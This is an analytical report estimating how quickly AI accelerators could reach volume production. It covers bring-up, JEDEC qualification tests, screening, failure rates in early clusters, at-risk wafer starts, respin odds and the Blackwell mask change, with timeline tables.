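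Programmers at chip companies commonly start up the firmware on an emulator so they can fix its bugs before the chip arrives. If the emulator is a thousand times slower than the chip, ten seconds of the chip's work takes nearly three hours, so programmers mostly run small pieces of an AI model.

The preparation can save months. *MOSAIX Qualification System for ALICE ITS3* (2025) describes an emulator for a sensor chip for a particle detector at CERN. The whole chip did not fit on the emulator, so the engineers copied nearly all of its control and data logic and simplified the rest. They also modelled the power switches, so the control software had to turn on each part of the chip before using it. The team found problems that would have caused months of delay if they had appeared only in the finished chip.

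Emulators reproduce a chip's logic but not its heat, power delivery or analogue circuits. *ZynqParrot* (2025) describes a 28-nanometre test chip that passed its basic tests on the first day of bring-up, even though power and packaging problems kept it from running at normal voltage.

AI agents may also be weaker on physical problems. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 232 experiments in which an AI agent took an encryption accelerator from design code to a working FPGA. The agent succeeded in 77% to 85% of documentation and research experiments, but in only 50% to 53% of those on synthesis and bring-up. It failed most often when the only clues to a fault were in the hardware. This was a single project, and an AI with direct control of the lab instruments might do better.

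The same accelerator passed all its standard tests despite a serious fault. One circuit checked results before the memory had delivered the last of the data, and the fault appeared only on the fifth pass through a retry loop. Even a company that trusts its AI's design would be wise to run real workloads on the chip before deploying thousands.

Characterisation maps the conditions in which the chip works. Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips* describes stations where engineers vary function, voltage and temperature on chips, boards and whole servers. Engineers can do much of this in parallel. For example, six voltages, five temperatures and ten clock speeds make 300 combinations. At half an hour each, testing them all on one chip would take 150 hours, but dividing them among 20 chips could cut that to 7.5 hours.

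Bring-up and characterisation could plausibly take about a week if the design has no faults, the software is ready and the instruments are automated. If the design may contain faults, there is no firm limit, because one obscure fault can take weeks to explain. OpenAI used its own models to help bring up Jalapeño, but its engineers had still spent about three months on lab work by late August.

### Ageing a chip for 1,000 hours

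Qualification tests compress years of wear into weeks. Chipmakers usually follow JESD47, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*, a standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. The figures here come from the 2018 edition. The current edition, issued in August 2025, may differ in detail.

The main test is high-temperature operating life. Engineers take 77 chips from each of three production lots and run them for 1,000 hours, or just under 42 days. They keep the silicon at 125 °C or hotter and the supply voltage at or above its rated maximum. All 231 chips must still work at the end. Qualcomm's *Part reliability* lists the same temperature, duration, sample and pass requirement for one of its products.

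If a share $p$ of all chips would fail this test, the chance that 231 randomly chosen chips all pass is $(1-p)^{231}$. Setting that chance to 10% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.1^{1/231} \approx 1.0\%$$

A test with no failures therefore shows, with 90% confidence, that no more than about 1% of chips would fail. This is a fairly weak guarantee for a large fleet. A product with a 0.5% failure rate would still pass the test 31% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% at the same confidence would require testing about 2,300 chips without a failure.

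The test stands for a longer period of normal use because heat speeds up many kinds of wear. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius formula:

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the acceleration factor, the temperatures are in kelvin, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin). The activation energy, $E_a$, measures how strongly a kind of wear depends on temperature. With JEDEC's example value of 0.7 eV, chips at 125 °C age about 78 times as fast as chips at 55 °C, so the 1,000 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to about nine years at 55 °C.

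An accelerator under heavy load can run much hotter than 55 °C, and some kinds of wear have a lower activation energy. Either one reduces the operating time that the test represents.

| Silicon temperature in use | 1,000 hours at 125 °C stand for, at 0.7 eV | At 0.4 eV |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 8.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 70 °C | 3.0 years | 9 months |
| 85 °C | 1.1 years | 5 months |
| 100 °C | 5 months | 3 months |

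Even the full 1,000-hour test covers only about a year of use at 85 °C. JEDEC recognises that this may be shorter than a product's required lifetime and recommends adding wear data from special test structures on wafers.

Stressing the chips harder would shorten the test. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 300 hours at 150 °C cause about as much wear as 1,000 hours at 125 °C. JEDEC also allows testers to raise the voltage, which speeds up some kinds of wear, including the breakdown of insulating layers. But too much stress can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and the memory stacks in an accelerator's package may not tolerate as much heat as the processor. AI could help choose the test conditions and spot early signs of wear in the measurements, but it could not safely replace the stress test unless engineers already had good data on how similar chips age.

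### What the standard already allows a company to skip

Qualification involves several other tests, which run on separate chips at the same time. The total time therefore depends on the longest one.

| Test | Conditions | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operating life | 125 °C, powered | 231 | 42 days |
| High-temperature storage | 150 °C, unpowered | 75 | 42 days |
| Humidity | 110 °C and 85% humidity, powered | 75 | 11 days |
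| Temperature cycling | 2,300 cycles between 0 and 100 °C | 75 | 48 days at two cycles an hour |
| Early-life failures | 125 °C, powered | Depends on the target | 2–7 days |

The standard sets the number of temperature cycles but not how fast to run them, so the 48-day estimate depends on the assumption that a large package can heat and cool fully in half an hour. If the package needed an hour, temperature cycling would take 96 days and set the length of the whole programme. The alternative of 1,500 cycles between 0 and 125 °C would take 31 days at two cycles an hour.

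The first four tests use 456 chips, so the first thousand units would be enough for them. But JEDEC requires samples from the same site and process as the final product, so chips from a small, fast prototype line would not count towards qualifying chips from a larger fab.

If a new design belongs to a family the company has already qualified, the standard requires one lot instead of three, so the company does not have to wait for later lots. Family members share a manufacturing process, design rules and similar circuits. The same rule covers a respin. JEDEC also accepts suitable data from related products in place of some tests. For a new chip on an established process, the foundry does not have to repeat its basic studies of how transistors and wires wear out.

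A few tests must always use the new chip itself. Engineers check its resistance to static electricity, its electrical behaviour across the temperature range, and its tendency to latch up (form an unwanted short circuit that lasts until someone cuts the power). These checks need few chips and should take only days if the equipment is ready.

Companies can also test a third as many samples when each chip is unique and expensive, which could well apply to an accelerator. Testing fewer chips doesn't save time. If none of the 77 chips fail, the upper limit on the share that would fail, at 90% confidence, rises from 1% to 2.9%.

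JEDEC's standards are voluntary, and a supplier and its customer can agree on different tests. A company that designs chips for its own data centres is both supplier and customer, so it can choose the tests itself.

### Checking every chip

The usual ten weeks for packaging and test already include screening every unit, and a manufacturer can screen more chips per day by adding test machines.

Some manufacturers also run each chip hot for a short time to weed out those that would fail early. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), an international standard, describes this "burn-in" as a short form of the high-temperature test. A day of burn-in would add a day to each chip's schedule, which would hardly delay the first deployment, but the expense would be substantial. A factory making a million accelerators a year would have about 2,700 in its ovens at any time, and at Jalapeño's 700-watt rating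 they would draw 1.9 megawatts.

Screening misses many bad chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres pass factory tests but prove defective during their lifetimes. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. Around 1,000 per million are more dangerous because they sometimes produce wrong answers without any error message.

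At these rates, a 100-megawatt fleet of 80,000 accelerators would contain about 400 defective chips, 80 of which would silently corrupt data. Google's known defective machine-learning chips gave roughly one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking. If the 80 chips failed that often in ordinary use, the fleet would produce a wrong output about every 14 hours.

Longer screening might catch more defective chips, but manufacturers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical. Even a few days of tests in the data centre found only 12% of the defective machines on one of Google's server platforms, and the rest were found after deployment.

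AI can help manufacturers choose which tests to run. Wang cites an exploratory study at the chipmaker NXP that proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the test items for some devices. Test time could fall by much less than that if the dropped items were quick to run, and leaving out a test that chips rarely fail could let more bad chips through. Buying more test machines would be safer for a company in a hurry.

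### What unreliable accelerators cost in use

The best evidence on how often immature hardware fails comes from Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025), which describes the first months of a cluster of "early-life" accelerators. A group of more than 1,600 averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. Other clusters with published data had far fewer failures for their size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs and cites Meta's figures from training Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta.

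| Cluster | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 accelerators per day |
|---|---|---|
| Early-life accelerators, more than 1,600 (*SIGMA*) | 5.52 a day | Up to 3.5 |
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 17 in 55 days | 0.6 |
| Up to 16,384 H100s, Llama 3 (Lablup) | 419 in 54 days | 0.5 |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 0.3, at eight GPUs per server |
| 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | One every 18 minutes | 0.8 |

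The early-life cluster failed about 4 to 12 times as often as the others. The comparison is rough, because each company counts failures differently and some of the failures had nothing to do with the accelerators. It also doesn't show what skipping qualification would do, since *SIGMA* does not describe how the manufacturer had tested its chips. New firmware, drivers and servers probably caused many of the problems.

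A higher failure rate near the start of a product's life is normal. *AIReSim* (2026) describes the usual "bathtub" curve, in which systematic hardware faults concentrate at the beginning and end, and failures in between are mostly random.

Microsoft's biggest loss was in useful work. Its improvements raised the cluster's effective utilisation 7.9-fold to 94.45%, which implies that it started at about 12%. A company that rushed chips into a data centre in that state would gain little at first. But Microsoft deployed new management software in April 2025, and by July a job on 2,048 accelerators could run for more than 79 hours without interruption. The software checked machines before assigning them work and cut the average time to restart a failed job from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes.

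Software faults can be harder to trace on new hardware. Microsoft's engineers spent four days diagnosing a numerical bug in one common routine because they couldn't easily tell whether the system or their training method was at fault. Silent errors also occur on mature hardware. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days.

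Chip failures waste more time in training than in serving users, because a large training job usually stops when any one of its chips fails. At the early failure rate in *SIGMA*, a 2,048-chip job would run for about 3.4 hours between failures. It would lose 42% of its time if each recovery took 2.5 hours, and about 5% if each took ten minutes. A 128-chip rack that served users independently of the others would fail only about every 54 hours, and would lose 4% or 0.3% of its time with the same recovery times. A company could therefore start by using untried chips to serve users, which is what OpenAI designed Jalapeño for.

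It could also keep spare chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on an American research supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. Failures are easier to manage when a few machines cause many of them, as is often the case. In Lablup's cluster of 63 machines, three accounted for more than half of the times operators took a suspect machine out of service.

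### Deploying before the tests finish

The argument for shortening qualification is that chips could be in use during the weeks spent testing. Suppose a new accelerator will be obsolete three years after it could first have gone into service. Waiting 42 days for the high-temperature test then takes away 3.8% of its useful life, which is about as bad as losing 3.8% of the chips on the first day. Deploying early would be worthwhile if it increased losses by less than that, and a company racing its competitors might accept larger losses.

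The larger danger is a fault that all the chips share, such as a weak solder joint that cracks after six months. Continuing the tests after deployment gives some protection, because the chips in the ovens age faster than those in the data centre. If the company tests chips for $t_0$ hours before deployment and keeps going, then after $t$ hours in service the test chips are ahead by

$$A(t_0 + t) - t$$

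hours of equivalent use. At 85 °C and 0.7 eV, $A$ is about 9.8. After a week of testing, the test chips would have aged by 68 days before any others entered service. When the 1,000 hours were up, the deployed chips would have worked for 35 days and the test chips would have aged by more than 400. A common wear problem would therefore probably appear in the lab about a year before it reached the fleet.

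This works only for wear that heat speeds up. Solder cracks depend more on temperature swings, so the company would also need to keep the cycling test ahead of the fleet. A fault that affected one chip in a thousand would probably not appear among a few hundred test chips.

OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño comes close to this. Reliability testing is due to continue after the first deployment, though the company does not appear to be skipping the tests before it.

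At a minimum, a careful company in a hurry would complete the checks for static electricity and latch-up, the 11-day humidity test and a week of early-life testing. If none of 916 chips failed the early-life test, the company could conclude, with only 60% confidence, that at most 0.1% of chips would fail early. Including a week of bring-up before the tests, the minimum at an existing plant is about three weeks. A purpose-built plant with ovens, test boards and software ready could start the stress tests a day or two after the chips arrive, for a total of about two weeks. If the package were already qualified, the humidity test would be unnecessary and the process-time minimum would be one week.

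These times apply to deployment. The fab could start volume wafers earlier if the company accepted the risk of scrapping them. Each respin to fix a design error would require repeating at least some of the testing.

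## Can production start before the first chips have been tested?

A foundry can start volume wafers as soon as it has the first masks, months before anyone has tested a chip. If the design is right, this saves the time for a second pass through the fab and the packaging line, about three months in an existing plant at top priority. An error in the design may force the company to scrap thousands of wafers. For an AI accelerator the risk is usually worth taking, because the company would lose far more money from the delay than from scrapping the wafers. The main exception is a company that could have used the same wafers for an older chip that is nearly as good.

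### Two orders of work

In the cautious approach, the foundry makes and packages a small first lot, and engineers test the samples. The foundry starts volume wafers only after the engineers approve the design, so the company waits for wafer processing and packaging twice. In at-risk production, the foundry starts the volume wafers alongside the first lot or soon after it, and finished chips are ready when the engineers approve the design.

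A company can also have the fab stop partway through volume production, either before adding the wiring layers or after finishing the wafers but before packaging them. The table gives the wait between approval and the first volume chips in each case. The calculations use wafer times of 120, 60 and 20 days, packaging times of 70, 35 and 14 days, and the assumption that half of the mask layers are wiring.

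| Work on volume wafers before approval | Wait at normal pace | Wait at existing-plant minimum | Wait at purpose-built minimum | Lost if the transistors are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 days | 95 days | 34 days | Nothing |
| Processed up to the wiring | 130 days | 65 days | 24 days | Half-finished wafers |
| Finished but not packaged | 70 days | 35 days | 14 days | Finished wafers |
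| Finished and packaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wafers, packages and memory |

Engineers can also probe the first wafers as soon as they leave the fab, before the samples are packaged, and this will catch many logic faults. At the existing-plant pace, if the foundry started volume wafers after three days of probing, the first volume chips would arrive about 42 days after approval instead of 95. The company would also avoid risking any volume wafers on an obviously broken design. Engineers would still need a finished package to test the links to memory and the chip's behaviour at full power.

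Starting some production at risk, before testing is finished, is probably routine already. TSMC now takes nine months from around tapeout to mass production, according to the Liberty Times account of Jun He's speech. Finishing the tests before starting volume production would take more than ten months, even if the first samples went through as hot lots. So TSMC's customers must be committing to volume before they finish testing, unless "mass production" here means only starting the wafers.

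### Stopping before the wiring

A fab builds the transistors first, then adds the wiring above them one level at a time. An advanced chip has more than a dozen wiring levels, and each needs masks for the wires and for the vertical connections to the level below. If new wiring can fix a fault, the fab can keep the transistors and replace only a few masks. Designers prepare for this by scattering unused logic gates across the chip so that a later wiring change can connect them.

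The fix is fastest if the fab has wafers that it stopped below the lowest changed layer. A respin then delays the programme by

$$D = b + M + cW + P$$

where $b$ is the time engineers need to find the fault once the chips arrive, $M$ is the wait for the first new mask, $W$ is the full time in the fab, $c$ is the share of layers still to process, and $P$ is the time for packaging and test. The formula leaves out the redesign itself, which AI would do in days at most. Only the fab time, $cW$, depends on where the wafers stopped.

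| Starting point for the fix | Normal pace | Existing-plant minimum | Purpose-built minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wafer | 120 days | 60 days | 20 days |
| Wafer held below all the wiring | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Wafer held below the top eight layers | 12 days | 6 days | 2 days |

Held wafers can save up to 108 days at the normal pace but only 18 days in a purpose-built fab, because a new wafer is quick to make there.

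Nobody knows in advance which layer will need to change, so a careful company would hold batches of wafers at several stages of fabrication. Production at risk spreads wafers across these stages almost automatically, because a fab that starts new wafers every day will have some at every stage when the engineers find the fault. It can then stop the ones that have not reached the faulty layer, but only at stable points, because some steps must follow the previous one within hours.

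### How often the first version works

The published rate of first-time success is low and falling. Harry Foster, who runs the Siemens EDA survey, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the rate was historically around 30%. It fell to 24% in Siemens' 2022 survey, 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

The 2026 figure represents about 16 of the 320 participants who work on custom chips. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%, still well below 14%. Siemens EDA recruited participants the same way in 2024 and 2026 but differently before then, so the fall from 30% is less certain than the latest drop. Many designers of processors and AI accelerators took part in 2026, which makes the result more relevant here but could also explain part of the decline if their chips are harder to get right.

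Companies new to chip design seem to do worst. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 as especially sharp among companies that used to buy their chips, including large cloud providers.

Volume wafers started early could still be usable in some of the 95% of cases where the first version falls short. The survey counts how many versions a project needed before production, and a company may make another because the chip is slower than planned or too expensive to make. A company in a hurry could sell or use such a chip anyway. It could also work around some faults in software, or switch off a faulty unit. Jalapeño's B0 version, for example, improved efficiency, although the first samples already ran at their target speed. The risk of production before testing depends on how likely a fault is to make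 the first version useless, and nobody publishes that probability.

### Blackwell's mask change

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU worked but had a fault that threatened production. In May 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected shipments to start in the quarter ending in July, according to Quartz. Customers received samples that quarter. But according to CRN's *Nvidia*, by early August there were reports of a delay of three months or more, with the first version moving from the third quarter of the year to the fourth.

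Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2025 Results*, published on 28 August, confirmed that the company had changed a GPU mask to improve yield and had scheduled the production ramp for the quarter from November to January. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* (2024) reported that Huang told analysts the same day that the new mask was complete and the chip had needed no functional changes. Huang later called the problem a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault. Hsiao's *Nvidia takes full Blackwell delay accountability* dates these remarks to 23 October.

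Accounts of the physical cause differ. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, blamed the new CoWoS-L package, which has small silicon bridges embedded in an organic interposer. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, which warps the package. They also reported a rumour that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top few wiring layers of the GPU and its solder bumps. According to a Taiwanese press report cited by TrendForce, the problem was in the metal layers, and Nvidia had solved it by July without a new tapeout. Both accounts are compatible with a fix confined to the upper layers.

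The length of the delay also suggests that Nvidia held partly finished wafers. At the normal pace, changing the top eight layers of held wafers would take about 103 days from the new design to finished chips, close to the reported delay of three months or more. Starting again from bare wafers would take 211 days. This evidence is only suggestive, since no public account describes Nvidia holding wafers, and TSMC could have processed new wafers faster than normal.

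Customers waited less than the early reports implied. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reports that shipments of servers with 72 GPUs slipped from early November to January, then moved up to the first week of December. Patel and colleagues expected the fault and a shortage of CoWoS-L capacity to reduce volume more than they delayed the first shipments.

Nvidia wrote down $908 million that quarter, mainly for failed Blackwell parts, according to The Next Platform. It must therefore have built up a lot of Blackwell material before it had a good mask, which amounts to production at risk. The writedown was less than four days of the company's gross profit. Some production lines also stood idle for a time, according to press reports summarised in Nomad76's *Design Issues May Postpone Launch of NVIDIA's Advanced Blackwell AI Chips*. Nvidia made up part of the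 shortfall by selling more of its older Hopper GPUs.

### Which faults better design can remove

An AI that designed chips better than any human team would presumably need fewer respins. The reduction would depend on how many faults it could find by calculation before the first chips were made.

| Fault | Can calculation find it before manufacture? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Yes, if the specification is right | New wiring |
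| Clash between firmware and hardware | Mostly, by emulating both together | New firmware |
| Signal that arrives too late | Mostly, within the accuracy of the foundry's models | Slower clock or new wiring |
| Weak analogue link to memory | Partly | New settings or new transistors |
| Overheating or voltage dips | Partly, if the workload is known | Lower power limit or new wiring |
| Warped package | Partly, with good data on the materials | New package parts |
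| Layout that prints badly | Only if the foundry has measured similar patterns | New masks |

The optimistic case is that AI could check far more of the logic than human teams have time for. Logic and functional errors were still the leading cause of respins in the 2024 survey, according to eeNews Europe. AI might also be good at finding faults that arise when separately tested parts are combined. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail because of interactions between firmware, workloads and power, even though every block is correct and all the formal proofs pass. Different teams often own these parts and may never have written down what they assumed about the other parts. A single AI system that worked on the whole chip could keep track of those assumptions much better.

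The pessimistic case is that even a better designer has to rely on the foundry's models. Wang makes the general point that proving a property of a model does not show that the model matches the device. Foundries base their models on measurements of test structures and earlier products. If nobody has measured how a new arrangement of transistors behaves at 90 °C, more reasoning will not replace the measurement. The problem is worst for analogue circuits, because small variations between transistors that a logic gate would tolerate can spoil a fast memory link.

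Both sides could cite Blackwell as evidence. Engineers know how much silicon and resin expand when heated, and they can simulate warping, so a better designer with more computing power might have caught the problem. Huang called it a design flaw, which supports this view. But how much a CoWoS-L package bends also depends on how the resin cures and how precisely the machines place the bridges, and both are hard to know before a factory has made thousands of packages.

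The safest way for AI to avoid respins is therefore to design conservatively. It could reuse proven circuits and packages and leave wide safety margins, though the margins would reduce performance somewhat. The company could also make small test chips in advance to measure any circuit it expected to need. Since another design would cost almost nothing, it could tape out two versions with different analogue circuits and pay for a second set of masks. If each version had a 20% chance of a serious fault and the faults were independent, both would fail only 4% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because an error in the foundry's models could easily affect both.

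A conservative accelerator designed by a very capable AI might have a 15% chance of a fault that blocks production, and one with a new type of package might have a chance closer to 40%. Both figures are guesses, and the survey can't confirm them because it covers human teams and includes milder faults.

### The expected delay

With two kinds of respin, Wang's formula for the expected delivery time becomes

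$$E[T] = T_1 + p_w D_w + p_f D_f$$

where $T_1$ is the first-pass time, $p_w$ and $D_w$ are the probability and delay of a respin that changes only the wiring and uses held wafers, and $p_f$ and $D_f$ are those of a respin that starts from bare wafers. If engineers find the fault within a week, the delays are as follows.

| Respin | Normal pace | Existing-plant minimum | Purpose-built minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
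| Wiring only, with held wafers | 158 days | 79 days | 36 days |
| Full, from bare wafers | 218 days | 109 days | 46 days |

The next table gives the average number of days that respins add to the first pass. Its last row applies the 2026 survey's 95% failure rate, as if every respin blocked production.

| Chance of wiring respin | Chance of full respin | Normal pace | Existing-plant minimum | Purpose-built minimum |
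|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 27 days | 13 days | 6 days |
| 30% | 10% | 69 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 40% | 30% | 129 days | 64 days | 28 days |
| 50% | 45% | 177 days | 89 days | 39 days |

The 13-day delay in that row is an average over the 85% of chips that would have no delay from this cause and the 15% that would be two and a half to three and a half months late.

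The table also includes only one respin, while most participants in the survey needed several. If every version had the same independent chance $p$ of a blocking fault, the average number of respins would be $p/(1-p)$. That is 0.25 at a probability of 20%, one at 50% and four at 80%. At 109 days each, four respins would take well over a year. Assuming a constant chance is too pessimistic for most projects, because engineers learn from each version. But some faults hide others. For example, engineers cannot test a chip's performance under load if it cannot start up.

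Production at risk leaves these delays unchanged, but it removes the second manufacturing pass that would otherwise follow approval, whether the approved version is the original or a corrected one. A company that started production of every version before testing it would save 95 days in an existing plant, however many respins it needed, but would pay for scrapped wafers each time a version failed.

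### When the bet pays

Suppose first that the fab has spare capacity. Starting volume wafers early is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a blocking fault, $G$ is the profit from having volume chips sooner, and $C$ is the cost of the scrapped wafers.

A company that plans to make a million accelerators a year would start about 90 wafers a day. At the existing-plant minimum, engineers would find a fault about 102 days after the first wafers started, and by then the fab would have started about 9,200 wafers. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, $C$ is $184 million. If the design is right, the company gains 95 days of output, or 260,000 accelerators. At a profit of $10,000 each, $G$ is $2.6 billion, and starting early is profitable on average as long as the chance of a blocking fault is below 93%. At a profit of $1,000 each, the limit is still 59%.

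These figures are rough, but they could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion. Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. Nvidia earned a gross profit of about $790 million a day in the quarter to July 2026, based on the revenue and margin in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. At that rate, Nvidia would earn back a loss as large as the Blackwell writedown in little more than a day.

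Packaging at risk is harder to justify. In the same example, about 3,800 wafers would have left the fab by the time engineers found the fault. Packaging all their good dies would use as many as 900,000 HBM stacks, which the company could not recover from faulty packages. While HBM is scarce, it makes sense to finish the wafers but package only enough chips for testing and early use. This gives up 35 of the 95 days.

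Wafers are scarce too, which changes the calculation for a company that already sells a good chip. A scrapped wafer then costs it the older chips it could have made instead. If those are worth $v_{\text{old}}$ per wafer and the new ones $v_{\text{new}}$, the bet pays only if

$$p < 1 - \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{new}}}$$

A new chip worth twice as much as the old one justifies up to a 50% risk that the untested design fails, but one worth 25% more justifies only a 20% risk. Nvidia arguably had little reason to take such a risk in 2024, when The Next Platform considered Hopper more profitable than Blackwell and saw no urgent need to replace it. A newcomer that has reserved wafers but has no older chip to make from them has much less to lose by starting early.

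## What do the stages add up to?

An accelerator given top priority in today's plants could go from specification to volume production in about four and a half months, or nearly eight if the company tests the first chips before starting volume wafers. Factories built for speed could cut this to between two and three and a half months. Jalapeño and Rubin both need a year or more just to get from tapeout to volume production, and most of the extra time comes after the first samples arrive.

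### The sum

If the company starts volume wafers before anyone has tested the chip, the total is

$$T_{\text{risk}} = T_{\text{design}} + M + Nd + P + B$$

where $T_{\text{design}}$ is the time AI needs for design, $M$ is the wait for the first masks, $N$ is the number of mask layers, $d$ is the number of days per layer, $P$ is packaging and test, and $B$ is bring-up and qualification. If volume wafers wait for the test results, they need their own trip through the fab and the packaging line:

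$$T_{\text{cautious}} = T_{\text{risk}} + Nd + P$$

Both formulas assume that the design has no faults, that suppliers already make the package, and that the company has already reserved its wafers, memory and packaging.

The table gives the number of days for each stage, with a range in brackets. A dagger (†) marks an assumption or extrapolation, and a double dagger (‡) marks a company's target.

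| Stage | Existing-plant minimum | Purpose-built minimum | Process-time minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI design and verification | 15† (3–21) | 15† (3–21) | 3† (3–15) |
| First masks | 7† (7–14) | 5† (4–5) | 3† |
| Wafer processing, 80 layers | 60 (45–63) | 20† (15‡–30) | 7† (5–14) |
| Packaging and test | 35† (28–49) | 14† (12–24) | 6† (6–12) |
| Bring-up and qualification | 21† (14–60) | 14† (9–44) | 7† (7–42) |
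| Total with production at risk | 138 (97–207) | 68 (43–124) | 26 (24–86) |
| Second pass through fab and packaging | 95 (73–112) | 34 (27–54) | 13 (11–26) |
| Total in the cautious order | 233 (170–319) | 102 (70–178) | 39 (35–112) |

The range for each total runs from the sum of the low figures to the sum of the high ones, so a result near either end is unlikely. The high figures for qualification apply to a company that completes the 1,000-hour reliability test before deploying any chips. The 15-day figure is Rapidus's target for hot lots.

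Of the main stage figures, only the 60 days for wafers in an existing plant has no dagger. In a forum thread started by jms_embedded, *Durations of process steps?*, an engineer wrote that their company had paid TSMC an extra $2.5 million to get a 5-nanometre lot ten days sooner. The engineer added on the thread's second page that even at that priority, the lot took about two months. An anonymous post is weak evidence for the 60-day figure, but it agrees with the pace of the fastest modern fabs. An accelerator could take somewhat longer, since Ishimaru's slides show almost twice as many EUV masks at 3 nanometres as at 5.

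Another participant in the thread put the average cycle time at 2.5 to 3.5 times what a lot would need in an empty fab. At that ratio, a 120-day cycle would take 34 to 48 days in an empty fab, far more than the seven days in the last column. Much of the difference comes from moving wafers in lots of 25, because each wafer has to wait for the rest of its lot. An existing plant can let a lot skip queues, but it can't easily remove that wait.

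The table has no separate row for the ramp. A new chip on an established process may need one round of corrections to improve its yield. In the cautious order, the second pass can serve as that round. If production starts at risk, engineers can probe the first wafers for three days and then immediately start corrected ones, which would be ready on day 180 in an existing plant and day 77 in a purpose-built one. The totals of 138 and 68 days therefore apply only if the yield is good enough from the start.

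### A specification finished on 1 January

Suppose a company finishes its specification on 1 January 2027 and wants a million accelerators a year from existing plants. The main figures in the table give these dates:

- 16 January: AI finishes the design, and the company tapes out.
- 23 January: The first masks arrive, and the fab starts the sample wafers. If the company accepts the risk, the fab also starts 90 volume wafers a day.
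- 24 March: The first wafers leave the fab.
- 28 April: The first packaged samples reach the lab.
- 19 May: The tests end, and the company approves the chip. The first thousand units can go into service.
- 22 August: Steady volume begins if the company waited for approval before starting volume wafers.

If the company starts production at risk, steady volume begins on 19 May. By then it would have around 57,500 packaged chips in stock, having accumulated about 2,740 a day since late April. If the yield needed a round of corrections, output would reach the full rate on 30 June.

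The shortened qualification uses almost a thousand chips before any reach a data centre, 916 for the early-life test and 75 for the humidity test. To supply the first thousand units as well, the company should plan for a sample batch of about 2,000 chips. That takes about 67 wafers, or three boxes, if half the dies work.

A fault that required a full respin would move the approval date from 19 May to 5 September. If a conservative design has a 5% chance of needing a full respin and a 10% chance of needing a wiring-only respin, which takes 79 days, the average delay is about 13 days.

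### Halving each stage

Halving one stage at a time in the existing-plant column has these effects:

- Wafer processing: saves 30 days with production at risk and 60 in the cautious order.
- Packaging and test: saves 17.5 days at risk and 35 in the cautious order.
- Bring-up and qualification: saves 10.5 days in either order.
- Design: saves 7.5 days in either order.
- First masks: saves 3.5 days in either order.

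Wafer processing takes the most time, at 43% of the total with production at risk and 52% in the cautious order, where it happens twice. But the order of work matters more than the speed of any one stage. A cautious company could save 95 days by starting volume wafers early. To save as much without changing the order, it would have to halve the time for both wafer processing and packaging.

Wafer processing is still the longest stage in the purpose-built column, at 20 of 68 days, but it dominates less, and halving it saves only ten days. Halving design saves 7.5 days, packaging and qualification seven each, and masks 2.5. In the cautious order, the savings from wafers and packaging double to 20 and 14 days. With a fab this fast, the days AI spends running design software make up 22% of the 68-day total.

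In the process-time column, wafer processing and qualification are the longest stages at seven days each, so halving either would save 3.5 days. Halving packaging would save three days, and halving either design or masks would save 1.5. If the chip needed a second pass, the savings from wafer processing and packaging would double. If the company insisted on the 1,000-hour test, the total with production at risk would rise from 26 days to 61, including 42 for the test.

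### Where a faster stage saves nothing

These savings assume that nothing else delays the chip. In practice, a company could spend a lot of money speeding up a stage and still not get its chips any sooner.

Masks are the simplest example. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI accelerator, allows two to three months to prepare a leading-edge mask set. If the fab waited for the whole set, the existing-plant total would rise from 138 days to between 192 and 222. But the fab can start when the first mask arrives, so only the first week of mask-making adds to the total, provided the mask shop keeps up. A fab that processes 80 layers in 60 days needs 1.33 masks a day. If the mask shop delivered only one a day, the wafers would take about 80 days, and doubling the fab's speed on every layer would save only nine hours.

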